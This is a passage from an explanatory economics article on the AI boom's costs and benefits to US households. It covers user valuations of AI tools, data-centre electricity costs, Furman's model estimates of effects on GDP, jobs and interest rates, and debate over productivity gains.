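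Egan and colleagues also give a reason to think users will keep much of the benefit. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers stay with a provider for a year, and many switch when a rival releases a better model. A company that raised its prices sharply would lose customers unless its model were much better than the others.

The $183 billion covers only people aged 18 to 64 who use AI tools themselves, so it excludes Joan, who is 70 and has no chatbot. It also leaves out benefits in the United States like those to a Swedish woman whose cancer AI finds early or an Indian farmer whose seed is saved by a text message. Losses to others are missing too, such as a website's lost visitors, a family's more expensive phone or a graduate's missing first job. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say their study leaves out such effects on others and may miss part of the value of AI built into search engines and customer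 service.

Part of a user's gain may also be a loss for someone else. A job applicant who would want $100 to give up ChatGPT for a month may value it because it helps her cover letter stand out from other applicants'. If every applicant gave it up, she might accept much less.

The typical user values AI at about $11 a month. The market monitor's estimate implies that data centres add roughly the same amount to the monthly bill of a PJM household drawing 2 kilowatts at the peak. Such a household about breaks even on these two items if it has one typical user. If nobody in it uses AI, it pays the higher bill without getting that benefit.

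### AI's effect on the wider economy

Households also feel the AI boom through economic growth, jobs and interest rates. Investment in computing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune's account of Furman's calculation. Furman cautioned that growth would not have been close to zero without this investment, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other businesses would have grown more.

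Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the US economy with and without the extra spending on data centres since mid-2024. He estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, the spending had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Together with the accompanying rise in the stock market, it had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 points. The economy produces about $34 trillion a year, so 0.6% is roughly $200 billion.

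The effect is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. The extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 point of that went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The rest raised demand in an economy that already had little slack, so in the model the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which makes mortgages more expensive. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, finds that data centres are pushing rates up but that lower investment in housing is offsetting this for now.

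Furman stresses that this is one model's answer. In *What If?*, his fuller set of simulations, he notes that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its builders estimated it from calm periods. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI-related investment added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Furman's figure is more useful for judging effects on households because it measures how much smaller the economy would have been without that investment, while the St. Louis Fed's measures how much of the recorded growth came from it.

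His simulation leaves out any gain in productivity, the amount each hour of work produces. Higher productivity is the main way AI could make people who never use it richer, through higher wages and cheaper goods. Furman believes a small gain is beginning to show, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He was more positive earlier in the year. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review by the economist Alex Imas, reports that revised government data had persuaded Furman that AI might be contributing to faster productivity growth.

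Two findings give reason for caution about crediting AI with recent US productivity growth. Carollo and colleagues find that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares growth in output per hour, which was about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, with a San Francisco Fed measure that grew by 0.07%. The Fed measure removes the effect of firms using existing workers and equipment more intensively, and also allows for how much equipment they have. If that measure is right, almost none of the recent gain came from better technology, including AI.

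The stock market accounts for about half of Furman's 0.6%, and its gains could reverse. Seven companies closely tied to the boom account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since the release of ChatGPT. If the building stopped and those gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Joan's retirement fund would fall, and some people who have never opened a chatbot would lose their jobs, though the slowdown in Furman's simulation is far from a recession.
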